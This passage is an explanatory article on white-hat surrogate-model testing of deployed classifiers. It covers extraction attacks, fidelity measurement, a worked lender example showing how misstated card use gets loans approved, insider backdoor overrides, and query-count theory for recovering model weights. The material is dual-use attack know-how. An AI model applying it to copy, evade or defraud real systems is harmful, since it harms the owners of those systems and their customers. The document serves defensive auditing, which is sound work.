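# Using surrogate models and white-hat attacks to test what an adversary could learn about a deployed model

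## What the exercise is and where it came from

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the outputs of another model, the target, from the same inputs. Attackers build surrogates to study systems whose inner workings they cannot see. The owner of such a system, or an outside auditor, can build one first to find out what an attacker would learn. Security practitioners call an attack carried out with permission, or in good faith, a white-hat exercise.

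A lender's website might use a model to decide loan applications. An applicant enters facts such as income, debts and years at the current address, and the site returns "approved" or "declined". A stranger could submit a thousand varied applications, or collect the answers that other people received, and use the pairs of inputs and outputs as training data for a copy of the model. The stranger could then try out any number of imaginary applicants on the copy without the lender noticing.

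A thousand or so queries can be enough to copy a simple model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used 1,150 queries to copy a credit-scoring decision tree on the commercial service BigML, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They had trained the original themselves on a public data set of German borrowers. A real lender's model would be harder to copy. The lender may ask for proof of identity with each application, and its model may draw on a credit-bureau record that the attacker can neither see nor change. Tramèr and colleagues call this second obstacle indirect access, meaning that the service computes some of the model's inputs by a process the attacker may not know.

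### Access, budget, fidelity and transfer

The stranger has black-box access to the lender's model, meaning they can see only its inputs and outputs. White-box access means seeing the parameters and the code. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, also counts the training data as part of what a white-box attacker knows. It uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its parameters. A surrogate is useful because the stranger has white-box access to it and can do anything to the copy that requires looking inside a model.

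The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker or tester may send to the target. It depends on price, rate limits, and the risk of discovery.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target agree. If $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the surrogate and $D$ a stated distribution of inputs, then

$$\text{fidelity}_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat f(x) = f(x)\right].$$

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a surrogate's fidelity, how often it agrees with the target, from its accuracy, how often it is right. A faithful copy repeats the target's errors. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani used a decision tree to copy a neural network that sorted wines by origin. The tree's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.913 against the network's answers and 0.755 against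 the true origins. The network itself scored 0.795 against the true origins, so much of the tree's apparent error came from copying the network's mistakes.

The subscript $D$ matters because a copy can match the original on some kinds of input and not on others. Tramèr and colleagues report two figures for each copy, one for inputs that resemble the training data and one for inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts. A copy of the lender's model could agree with it on 98% of ordinary applicants and still go wrong on unusual ones, such as a 20-year-old with a very high income and no address history. An attacker looking for unusual applicants the model would approve would care mostly about how well the copy matches it on those applicants.

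An attack transfers when it is worked out on a surrogate and also succeeds on the target. Suppose the stranger finds 100 false applications that the copy approves and submits them to the lender, whose model approves 60. The transfer rate is 60%. Jagielski and colleagues expect this rate to rise with the surrogate's fidelity.

### The explanation tools

An adversary with a copy of the model can get answers from it for free, but the answers alone don't explain how the model works. People use explanation tools to find out what drives a model's output, and six of these tools are relevant here.

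Partial dependence shows how the average prediction moves as one feature changes. Set every applicant's income to 20,000, leave the rest of each record alone, average the model's outputs, then repeat for 30,000 and so on. With $n$ records, where $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for the other features of record $i$, the curve is

$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\left(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\right).$$

Christoph Molnar warns in his textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* that when features are correlated, the plot's average includes impossible records, such as a person two metres tall who weighs under 50 kilograms. Opposite effects in two halves of the data can also cancel out and leave a flat line.

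A surrogate decision tree is a flowchart of thresholds fitted to the model's outputs. Each path from top to bottom is a rule, such as "approve if debts are under a third of income and the applicant has lived at this address for more than three years".

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It creates many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only near that input.

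SHAP also explains single predictions, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. A feature's average change is its attribution, and the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. If the average approval score is 0.60 and this applicant's is 0.35, the features might contribute −0.20 for debts, −0.10 for income and +0.05 for years at the address.

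A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes with a tiny change in each input. Computing one exactly requires white-box access and a smooth model, such as a neural network. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers value gradients because they show which way to move an input to change the model's decision.

A counterfactual is a nearby input that receives a different decision. For example, if an applicant with debts of 12,000 is rejected, a counterfactual could be an otherwise identical applicant with debts of 9,000 who is approved. The rejected customer can use this as advice, but an attacker can use it to locate a point just across the boundary between rejection and approval.

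Most of these tools need only a model's outputs, so the stranger could run them directly on the lender's model, but would have to pay for many predictions. A partial dependence curve with 20 points, averaged over 500 applicants, takes 10,000 predictions, several times as many as it took to copy the whole German credit tree. The stranger can get these predictions from a surrogate for free.

### Hall's proposal and the 2019 guidelines

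Researchers were querying models to build readable copies long before the practice had much to do with security. They did this to understand their own networks. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes Trepan, an early method that queries a neural network and grows a decision tree from the answers, checking as it goes how well the tree agrees with the network.

Patrick Hall, a data scientist at the software company H2O.ai, turned this into a security exercise in O'Reilly's 2019 *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*. Hall was concerned with the ordinary linear and tree-based models that a company trains on a fixed data set for business use. Hall argued that an attacker who can collect many predictions from such a model can train a surrogate and use it to plan further attacks. As defences, Hall suggested stricter authentication, limits on rapid queries,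 and "white-hat surrogate models". In this last defence, the owner trains surrogates to predict the model's outputs from its inputs, and observes four things.

- The accuracy bounds of different types of surrogate. How well does a linear model copy the target, and how well does a tree? (In the terms above, this is fidelity.)
- The trends that a surrogate picks up, such as the coefficients of a linear model. At the lender, these would show roughly how much an extra year at the same address is worth.
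- The segments, which the owner finds by counting how many people land in each node of a surrogate tree. These can give away the make-up of the lender's customers.
- The rules in a surrogate tree, and in particular how to pass for someone who gets a favourable answer.

The other three items depend on the first, because a trend in a surrogate that agrees with the target on only 70% of applicants may not exist in the target. Hall did not say how much agreement is enough or how many queries to allow, and the article contains no trial of the method. Hall presented it as a brainstorm and disclaimed any expertise in security.

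Later that year, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) formally recommended the idea in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*. They advised using explanation tools to test systems for vulnerability to model stealing, inversion and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data). The recommendation is a single sentence and gives no procedure. They also caution that surrogates are "usually approximate, low-fidelity explainers" and advise checking them against tools that work on the trained model itself. In their demonstration, they trained a model on data from a formula they had written, fitted a surrogate tree to the model, and compared the tree with partial dependence curves computed directly from the model. Both showed the same interactions between features. The model's owner can make this comparison freely, but an outsider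 has to query the model to do so.

Hall and colleagues also had good-faith outsiders in mind. Their example is the investigative newsroom ProPublica, which studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. According to Hall's earlier article, the reporters trained a surrogate on outside data matched to the tool's scores. Other researchers have criticised ProPublica's analysis. The guidelines take no position on its quality and cite it only as evidence that motivated outsiders can do this kind of analysis.

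The advice has since become more practical. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), which Hall co-wrote, points out that researchers publish their attacks in technical detail, so an organisation can try the known ones on its own public-facing models. A later O'Reilly book chapter, *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, shows readers how to attack their own classifier, including by model extraction. It compares a standard model with one constrained to be more transparent, to test whether transparency is an adequate defence.

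### Extraction, inversion and two uses of one copy

Hall's article calls all this "inversion by surrogate models", using "inversion" to mean any unauthorised removal of information from a model. Most researchers call copying a model through queries model extraction, or model stealing, and keep "model inversion" for attempts to reconstruct the private data behind a model. In the best-known case, researchers produced a recognisable picture of a person's face using only the person's name and access to a face-recognition system that returned confidence scores. According to NIST, such attacks yield something typical of a class in the training data and do not recover the training records themselves. *Warning Signs*, which Hall co-wrote and which appeared within a year of his article, uses both terms in the usual way.

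"Surrogate" is also used loosely. Packt's textbook section *Global surrogates* notes that the word usually means a readable model fitted to an opaque one, but that people also use an opaque model to approximate another when they have only its predictions. Security papers often write "substitute model" for the same thing.

"Model extraction" is also used as a favorable term. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) treats it as another name for building a readable surrogate, and Bastani and colleagues chose it for their method of explaining a model. In one test, they trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately left in a feature that gives the answer away, the time until recurrence. They then extracted small decision trees from ten versions of the model. The feature appeared in all ten trees, and at the top of six.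 Such a tree would show a developer a flaw to fix, but if the lender's model relied that heavily on something applicants can misstate, the tree would also show an outsider what to misstate.

So the same surrogate can be used to explain a model or to attack it, but the people who build surrogates for these two purposes usually start with different information. The method of Bastani and colleagues treats the model as a black box, but it uses the model's training data to decide which inputs to send. A developer has that data, while the stranger at the lender's website has to guess what applicants look like.

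### What an adversary may want to learn

The decision rules come first because they are valuable on their own. A competitor might want the lender's pricing logic, and a journalist might want to know whether people's postcodes count against them.

Other attackers only want an input that gets them a particular answer. Hall distinguishes two methods, adversarial examples and impersonation. In an adversarial example, the attacker engineers a combination of values, possibly a strange-looking one, that makes the model give that answer. In impersonation, the attacker copies the profile of someone the model favours, as when a casino guest falsifies details to look like the big spenders who get free rooms. Tramèr and colleagues note that when a model is meant to catch spam, malware or fraud, learning the model often amounts to learning how to evade it.

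Attackers also target facts about the training data. Membership inference is harmful when the data set itself is sensitive, such as a list of people who went bankrupt. An attacker may also want overall properties, such as what fraction of the records belong to one demographic group.

The last aim is to acquire the model's capabilities. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, which is a standard technique when the owner agrees but counts as extraction when done without permission. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that achieved performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with minimal resources. Jagielski and colleagues call extraction for this purpose theft, and extraction to prepare for later attacks reconnaissance. A thief wants an accurate copy and gains nothing from reproducing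 the target's mistakes, whereas someone planning to evade the lender's model needs a copy that makes the same mistakes. The owner therefore has to decide which adversary to imitate before a fidelity figure is of much use.

### Why an owner would work from outside

The lender can test its model with full access to the parameters, or it can train a copy using only the model's answers to queries. NIST explains that testers assume full, or white-box, access in order to measure a system against the worst possible adversary. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Because a white-box test may find a weakness that no outsider would find in a million queries, the surrogate exercise is useful for estimating what an outsider would find with, say, 5,000. That estimate helps the owner decide how many queries to allow or how much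 detail to return with each answer.

Another reason Hall gave is that a determined attacker with modern explanation tools can, over time, learn more about an overly complex model than its own team knows, particularly where staff turnover is high. A team can have the parameters on file and still not know what the model does with a given applicant.

The estimate is only as good as the tester's imitation of the adversary. Hall advised training the surrogate on the owner's own inputs, which at a lender are real applications that a stranger would not have. A tester who uses them will probably overstate what a stranger could learn, though the result may be about right for a former employee who kept a copy of the data. To imitate the stranger, the tester has to build queries from public information instead of customer records and stay within the budget. Once the surrogate is finished, the owner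 can evaluate it by comparing it with the target on as many real applications as it likes, which the stranger could not do.

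## How the exercise is carried out, with a worked example

Attack papers, audits and testing tools each cover part of the procedure. Put together, they give eight steps.

1. State what the adversary can see, what they know and how many queries they can send.
2. Collect inputs and the target's outputs, from existing logs or by sending chosen queries.
3. Train several kinds of surrogate on these pairs.
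4. Measure each surrogate's fidelity on inputs held back from training, and compare it with a trivial baseline.
5. Apply explanation tools to the surrogate.
6. Write down what the explanations predict about the target.
7. Test the predictions on the target, beside a control.
8. Fix the weakness and repeat.

An attacker who only wants a working copy can stop after step 4. The later steps check whether what the tester learned from the copy is true of the target.

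### Describing the adversary and collecting data

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is a reasonable outline for step 1. The tester then has to specify whether the service returns a bare decision or a probability, whether the adversary can choose the inputs, whether they have any realistic data, and whether they know what type of model they are attacking. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies all of these for its attacks on models of tabular data. The attacker sees a probability for each class, knows the target's model family, holds a sample of realistic inputs and can send at most 1,000 queries, or 100 for the smallest data set. The paper ties its conclusions to those conditions.

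The form of the output also determines which attacks are possible. Dreadnode's *Extraction*, the manual for a commercial testing tool, describes one attack that trains on full probabilities and another for services that return only a class.

The usual way to do step 2 is to send queries. The adversary does this in *Train Proxy via Replication*, an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE.

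The other way to build a surrogate is to train it on logs instead of querying the model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited four scoring systems without sending any queries, using data sets that already contained the scores. They began with two systems whose workings they could check. One was a published formula for scoring police stops, which gave three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. Their surrogate recovered all three weights and gave zero weight to every other input. The second was a Chicago Police score of a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. Tan and colleagues gave their surrogate 16 features, and it assigned importance only to the eight that the police say they use. The first test was very easy, because the formula was a simple sum and there were 126,457 records, but together the two tests show that logs can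 reveal which inputs a model relies on.

Using logs requires no queries and alerts nobody, but logs cover only the people who applied and may lack inputs that the target uses. Chosen queries can fill in unusual cases and change one input at a time, which step 7 requires.

### Training several surrogates and scoring them

Comparing different kinds of surrogate helps a tester work out why a copy is inaccurate. One of the systems Tan and colleagues audited was the risk score of Lending Club, an online lender, which runs from 2 to 36. A linear surrogate had a typical error (root-mean-square) of 3.27 points. A readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature reduced the error to 2.60, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reduced it to 2.48. So the lender's score is nonlinear, and the readable model captured most of the nonlinearity.

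COMPAS, the reoffending score from the ProPublica case, was harder to copy. Every kind of surrogate had an error of about 2 on a 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. When neither a more flexible surrogate nor more data helps, the target probably uses inputs the tester doesn't have.

Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test for missing features. They trained a second model on the same features to predict each person's actual outcome. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should make their larger errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is weak but clearly above zero. For the other three systems, it was zero or very close to it.

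Step 4 uses held-back inputs because a surrogate can memorise its training pairs. Even on held-back inputs, measured fidelity can be too high if the tester uses the same inputs to pick the best of several surrogates. Magara and colleagues point out that the reported result for an earlier attack, Autolycus, came from whichever of several copies agreed best with the target on the evaluation data. They instead report an average, taken over 20 copies when the target is a decision tree. A tester who trains several kinds of surrogate can avoid the problem by using one held-back set to choose the best and another to measure its fidelity.

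The tester should also report the query budget alongside the fidelity. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the two as "inseparable" and fixes the budget at 500 queries for its own extraction tests.

The trivial baseline is the fidelity of a "copy" that gives the same answer every time. If 99% of a shop's card payments are legitimate, a program that always answers "legitimate" agrees with a good fraud model about 99% of the time but would be useless to a fraudster. It would still pass Dreadnode's threshold for a functional clone, which is a fidelity above about 0.9. Dreadnode's tool also reports fidelity separately for each class, which would expose this program. For numerical outputs, testers can use $R^2$, which has a baseline built in. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the target's average output.

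### A lender's model, copied from its log

Suppose a lender wants to know what a former employee could do with a stolen log of past applications and decisions. All the figures in this example are invented. The former employee doesn't know what type of model the lender uses, and could submit perhaps 500 applications through a broker before anyone noticed. The lender's tester works within the same limits.

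The tester trains several surrogates on part of the log and compares them on a separate part. A small decision tree does about as well as the more complicated models, so the tester keeps the tree. Its two inputs are delay and card use. Delay is how late the applicant has been in paying past bills, and card use is the share of their credit-card limit that the applicant says they are using.

The tester then measures fidelity on a third part of the log, 10,000 applications of which the lender approved 6,000. They fall into the tree's three leaves, the end points of its paths, like this:

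| Leaf | Applications | Lender approved | Tree's answer | Tree and lender agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay, low card use | 5,500 | 5,390 | approve | 5,390 |
| Short delay, high card use | 1,500 | 300 | decline | 1,200 |
| Long delay | 3,000 | 310 | decline | 2,690 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | | 9,280 |

The tree's fidelity is 9,280 out of 10,000, or 92.8%. Always predicting approval would score 60%. The baseline makes 4,000 errors and the tree makes 720, so the tree removes

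$$\frac{4{,}000 - 720}{4{,}000} = 82\%$$

of the baseline's errors.

The 92.8% means that, for applicants like those in the log, the tree gives the lender's answer about 93 times in 100, with a sampling error of about half a point either way. The 82% is more useful for comparing lenders, because the value of a given fidelity depends on the lender's approval rate. At a lender that approves 95% of applicants, a copy with 92.8% fidelity would be less accurate than guessing that every applicant is approved.

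The tree reproduces 97% of the lender's refusals but only 90% of its approvals, so it predicts refusal too often overall. This hardly matters to an attacker trying to get an application approved, because when the tree predicts approval, it is right 98% of the time.

### Testing the tree's rule on the target

The tree suggests that a declined applicant with a short delay could get approved by stating a lower card use. The log can't show whether this works, because people with high card use may also tend to have small savings. If the lender's model based its decisions on savings instead, card use would still predict those decisions, but changing it would not affect them.

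Some explanation tools also report thresholds that can mislead. A surrogate tree's thresholds come from fitting the target's answers, but LIME's usually don't. Magara and colleagues explain that LIME by default divides each continuous feature at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a background data set. A LIME explanation that mentions "card use above 62%" might mean only that a quarter of applicants use more than 62% of their limit, while the target's answer could change at 45%.

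The tester writes down a prediction before sending anything. Lowering card use moves an application into the tree's first leaf, where the lender approves 98%. If the target uses the same rule, it should approve about 196 of 200 altered applications. If card use is only a stand-in for something else, approvals should be close to those in a control group. Writing the prediction first matters more for larger trees. A tree with 40 leaves suggests dozens of ways to alter an application, and a tester who tries them all will find a few that seem to work by luck.

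The tester randomly picks 400 of the 1,200 declined applications in the second leaf. In 200 of them, the tester lowers the stated card use to a value typical of the first leaf and changes nothing else. In the other 200, the controls, the tester instead changes the years at the current address, which the tree doesn't use. The target approves 150 of the first group and 10 of the controls.

Lowering stated card use raised the approval rate by 70 percentage points compared with the control, plus or minus about 7, so stated card use affects the target's decision. This holds for declined applicants with short delays. The tester has learned nothing about applicants with long delays, for whom the tree predicts refusal whatever their card use. The test also covered only the model. In the full lending process, an employee who checks card use against a credit report might catch the lie.

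The target turned down 50 of the altered applications, but the tree's rule predicted about four refusals. So the target also uses some factor that the tree lacks, and this factor counts against many of the declined applicants with high card use. The tester can look for it by comparing the 50 refused applications with the 150 approved ones.

The control group had 10 approvals, even though changing the address history should have no effect according to the tree. Either the target gives address history some weight, or it sometimes returns different answers for the same application. The tester could find out by using the 100 remaining queries to resubmit some unaltered applications.

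An impersonator who copies a complete application from the first leaf can still expect approval about 98% of the time, if the lender uses no inputs outside the log and doesn't notice the duplicate.

According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an attack will probably transfer if the stand-in models are "close enough" to the target. In this example, the tree agrees with the target on 92.8% of applications. The tree predicts that the attack it suggests will work 98% of the time, but against the target it works 75% of the time. The tester couldn't have worked out the 75% from the agreement rate.

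A real attacker would need far fewer than 400 queries. In MITRE's *Verify Attack*, the adversary uses very few queries, or an offline copy of the model, to confirm that an attack works, which makes the check hard to detect. With a 75% success rate, a fraudster who submits altered applications for three different people has about a 98% chance of at least one approval.

### Fixing the weakness and repeating

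The obvious fix is for the lender to get the card-use figure from a credit bureau instead of the applicant. The tester should then repeat the comparison with second-leaf applications that the first test didn't use. If the fix works, a false statement about card use should produce no more approvals than the control.

The second round also needs an adversary who knows about the fix. Autolycus, the attack that Magara and colleagues studied, used the interval boundaries in a service's LIME explanations to decide what to query next, so a service might try withholding them. But Magara and colleagues built an attack that calculates similar boundaries from the attacker's own data. On data sets with continuous features, its fidelity was 16.3 percentage points higher than Autolycus's against the same defence. A tester who had only rerun the old attack would have overestimated the defence. According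 to the entry on the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing*, skilled attackers may need 10 to 50 times fewer queries than a fixed defence allows for.

### An override that the surrogate misses

Now suppose someone at the lender has added a line of code that approves any application with a particular strange combination of values. Hall's O'Reilly article calls this a watermark attack and gives the example of an applicant aged 0 who has spent 99 years at the same address. In the invented log, this code accounts for 10 of the 310 approvals among applicants with long delays. The target would otherwise have declined all ten.

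The tree predicts refusal for these ten applicants and is wrong each time. A surrogate that reproduced the override perfectly would agree with the model on ten more applicants in 10,000, which would raise fidelity from 92.8% to 92.9%. This gain is a fifth of the half-point margin of error on the original figure, so a tester who looked only at fidelity would not notice that the tree had missed the override.

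Looking inside the third leaf doesn't help much either, because the tree already fails to explain 300 other approvals there and the ten look like those. If the tester picked 200 applications at random from that leaf for closer study, there would be about an even chance of picking none of the ten.

This is a serious limit on the exercise, because ten approvals that an insider can produce at will may matter more to the lender than the other 710 disagreements. An average over ordinary applications can't rule out special treatment of a few strange ones. The lender would have a better chance of finding the override by reading the code or checking all 310 approvals by hand.

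### The XGBoost chapter and Hall's notebook

The chapter *Red-Teaming XGBoost* in Hall, Curtis and Pandey's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (O'Reilly, 2023) lets readers carry out a version of the exercise themselves. The reader first trains the standard and the constrained model with XGBoost, a program that builds a model out of many small decision trees. The constrained model also has strong L2 regularisation, which penalises extreme values inside the model. The reader then attacks as an outsider would, through extraction and adversarial examples, and afterwards as an insider, by corrupting the training data and planting a backdoor. The insider attacks cover the kind of override that a surrogate can miss. The standard model also serves as a control for testing whether the constraints and regularisation help. The book's code is in a public repository.

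A course notebook by Hall (2020) works through an outsider's attack on a model that predicts credit-card default. The adversary has no customer records, so they guess the rough distribution of ten features, such as credit limits and recent payments, and simulate 10,000 customers. They then draw partial dependence curves from the target's predictions, along with the same kind of curve for individual customers. They use these curves to find one simulated customer whose predicted risk varies a great deal. Trying combinations of values for four of that customer's features gives them rows that the target scores from 0.127 to 0.650 for risk of default. They train a surrogate only after this, fitting a decision tree to the simulated customers and the target's predictions for them.

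The example shows well how much someone can learn by guessing, but it sets no limit on queries. The search over four features alone takes more than 130,000 predictions, and every point on every partial dependence curve takes another 10,000. An adversary who trained the surrogate tree first could have run both on it without querying the deployed model again, though the results would have been less accurate.

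The winning rows also contain odd values. The one with the lowest risk has a credit limit of 3.9 million and a payment-status code of 0.28, when the real codes are whole numbers. A lender that checked its inputs would reject that row. Hall describes the stolen tree as a "rough approximation" and compares it by eye with a surrogate from an earlier lecture. The notebook doesn't measure the tree's fidelity, so a reader can't tell how rough the approximation is.

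An earlier notebook by Hall (2019) shows the exercise from the model owner's perspective. The owner trains a constrained XGBoost model on the same credit data, uses Shapley values and partial dependence to guide a search for adversarial examples, and then runs the model on random data. Hall reports that these checks uncovered several problems with accuracy, drift and security.

### H2O's Model Security tool

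H2O.ai, where Hall worked when he proposed white-hat surrogates, sells a tool that automates part of the exercise. H2O.ai calls the test a "model inversion attack", using "inversion" as loosely as Hall's article does. According to *Create a model inversion attack*, the user enters the address of the deployed model and uploads two files: a validation set in the same format as the training data, and the initial attack samples, which are the rows the tool sends to the model. The tool then trains a surrogate to predict the model's outputs. The surrogate is a gradient boosting machine, a sequence of small trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before it. *Setting* lists what the user can adjust, including the number of trees, their depth, the learning rate and a multiplier that increases the number of attack samples.

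The results page, described in *Metrics*, gives the accuracy of the original and the surrogate, and the number of "flipped" predictions, where the two models' answers differ. If 72 predictions in 1,000 flipped, the fidelity would be 92.8%. The page doesn't list a trivial baseline, but the user can work one out from the table of the original model's predictions. A chart compares how certain the two models are for each value of a chosen feature. For example, it could show a lender that the surrogate is close to the original for homeowners but far off for tenants.

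H2O says in *Model inversion attack* that its test is meant to show how likely it is that a surrogate could come to resemble the original, which corresponds to steps 2 to 4. The tool trains only one kind of surrogate, so the user can't make the comparison between kinds that was so informative about COMPAS. H2O describes the understanding the surrogate gives of the original as "heuristic", and the test doesn't send altered rows back to the original alongside a control. The tool also has a separate adversarial attack and a membership test that builds on the surrogate. It works only with models made in H2O's Driverless AI software and deployed on its platform.

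Dreadnode's tool is more useful to an owner who wants to set a query limit, because it plots fidelity against the number of queries. With either tool, the user has to choose which adversary to imitate, which in H2O means picking the attack samples.

### Which finding calls for which remedy

Hall's article proposes more authentication, throttling (limits on rapid queries), several kinds of monitoring, and simpler models. Each addresses a different result of the exercise.

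Throttling helps most when fidelity rises slowly with the number of queries. If a useful copy takes 20,000 queries, a limit of 100 a day per customer means that the attacker needs 200 days. If 300 queries are enough, the attacker needs only three days and the limit achieves very little. Throttling also needs authentication, because an attacker who can open 50 accounts has 50 times the limit. The Alan Turing Institute notes that heavy legitimate use can look like extraction, so the owner may block real customers. In the example with the stolen log, neither remedy would prevent the copying, which uses no queries. They could only hinder the former employee's later tests.

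If a surrogate trained on made-up applicants is instead nearly as good as one trained on real ones, the lender should consider detecting inputs that look made up and refusing to score them. Hall calls this random data detection and suggests using an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary records and does badly on strange ones. It would probably catch an applicant with a payment code of 0.28, but it wouldn't catch someone who altered one field of a real application.

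If a test on the target succeeds, as it did with card use, the remedy is to monitor incoming applications. Hall recommends counting how many similar records arrive in a given period and sending suspicious ones to a person. The lender could look for applications that match a recent refusal in everything except card use. Hall also suggests tracking how many applications reach each part of the model. He quotes a colleague's example of a leaf that held 0.1% of the training data and then received 75% of live applications within an hour.

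Unexplained behaviour is the best reason for using a simpler model. The lender's tester found 50 refusals and 310 approvals that the tree couldn't explain. If the lender's staff can't explain them either, Hall's warning about overly complex models applies. Hall also suggests a milder remedy, which is to run a simple, trusted benchmark model alongside the complex one and send large disagreements to a person. A benchmark that declined applicants with long delays would flag all ten of the insider's approvals, but the reviewer would still have to spot what they had in common.

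Hall suggests that interpretable models might also be harder to hack because their workings are visible. For extraction, the credit-scoring tree that Tramèr and colleagues copied is evidence against this, since trees are among the most interpretable models. A simpler model helps the lender's staff understand what they have deployed, but if the exercise shows that outsiders can copy the model too easily, simplifying it may well make the problem worse.

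## What theory says queries can and cannot reveal

The tester in the lender example fitted a tree that only approximated the target. For some kinds of model, an outsider can calculate the target exactly.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression multiplies each of an applicant's $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and converts the total into a probability. Undoing the conversion gives

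$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w\cdot x+\beta,$$

so anyone who sees the exact probability $p(x)$ for an input $x$ has a linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $\beta$. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, $d+1$ queries are both necessary and sufficient, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the lender's model uses only debts, in units of 10,000, and years at the current address. An applicant with zero for both gets a probability of 0.731, which makes the left-hand side 1.0. Adding one unit of debt changes the probability to 0.622 and the left-hand side to 0.5. One year at the address and no debt gives 0.769 and 1.2. The constant is therefore 1.0, the weight on debts is −0.5 and the weight on years is 0.2. With these three values, the attacker can calculate the model's probability for any other applicant.

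The attacker can send all the queries in one batch, and the number needed does not depend on the amount of training data. Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries for their two-class models, and at most 113.

If the service returns only "approved" or "declined", the attacker can take one applicant of each kind and repeatedly halve the gap between them to find a point on the boundary, where $w\cdot x+\beta=0$. About $d$ such points determine the weights up to a common scale, so the attacker learns how much each feature counts relative to the others. The decisions don't reveal the scale, because doubling all the weights and the constant leaves every decision the same. This method took Tramèr and colleagues about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the service returned probabilities.

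A decision tree gives the attacker no such equations, since its output stays constant within each leaf. Tramèr and colleagues instead identified each leaf by the confidence value returned with the answer. They changed one feature at a time to find the values at which the confidence changed, then repeated the search in each new leaf. This took 1,722 queries for the German credit tree. A faster version took 1,150 but relied on BigML accepting incomplete records. The method works less well when leaves share the same answer and confidence. A tree built from a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of answer and confidence, and the copy made without incomplete records matched it on 92% of test inputs.

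### Reading a network from its gradients

An input gradient reveals even more than a probability. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so a single gradient query reveals all the weights. For a logistic regression, the gradient is $p(1-p)w$, and a service that returns both the probability and the gradient reveals the entire model in one answer. Some services might return gradients unintentionally, because saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, are often gradients or simple transformations of them. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, argues that calling such a service "black-box" understates what it discloses.

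Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the result to a small neural network. Their network has $h$ hidden units of a common type called ReLU. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

Here $A_i$ holds the weights going into unit $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on its output. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in input space. The network is linear between boundaries, so its gradient is constant there. The gradient jumps when the input crosses a boundary.

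Suppose there are two features, and the gradient is $(2,5)$ just before a kink and $(5,-1)$ just after it. The other units contribute equally on both sides, so subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves only the switching unit's $w_iA_i$, up to sign. The difference is $(3,-6)$, so the unit's weights on the two features are in the ratio 1 to −2.

The algorithm draws a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find the kinks along it. With high probability it finds one for each unit. It then solves linear equations to determine the signs. Milli and colleagues prove that $O(h\log h)$ queries are enough, so the number needed grows at most in proportion to $h\log h$, however many features there are. They assume that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out having more hidden units than features.

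For comparison, they say an attacker needs $\Omega(dh)$ queries, meaning at least in proportion to $dh$, when each query returns only the model's output. This bound comes from counting the unknown weights. A network with $d = 100$ features and $h = 50$ hidden units has about 5,000 weights. A gradient supplies 100 numbers and an output supplies one, so the attacker needs at least about 50 gradients or 5,000 outputs. Oksuz and colleagues describe the output requirement as applying to "label queries", but in Milli and colleagues' setting each query returns the network's numerical output, which carries much more information than a class label.

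The threat remains when explanations are turned off, because an attacker can estimate a gradient from outputs alone. They query one input, then query it again with each of its $d$ features changed slightly in turn, for $d+1$ queries in total. Milli and colleagues show that their algorithm still works this way, but needs about $d$ times as many queries.

### Deeper networks, and labels alone

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses kinks to recover networks with several hidden layers. It treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and studying the outputs.

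1. Search along random lines for kinks, using small differences between outputs to estimate gradients.
2. At each kink, measure how much the gradient jumps in each direction. This gives the ratios between one unit's weights.
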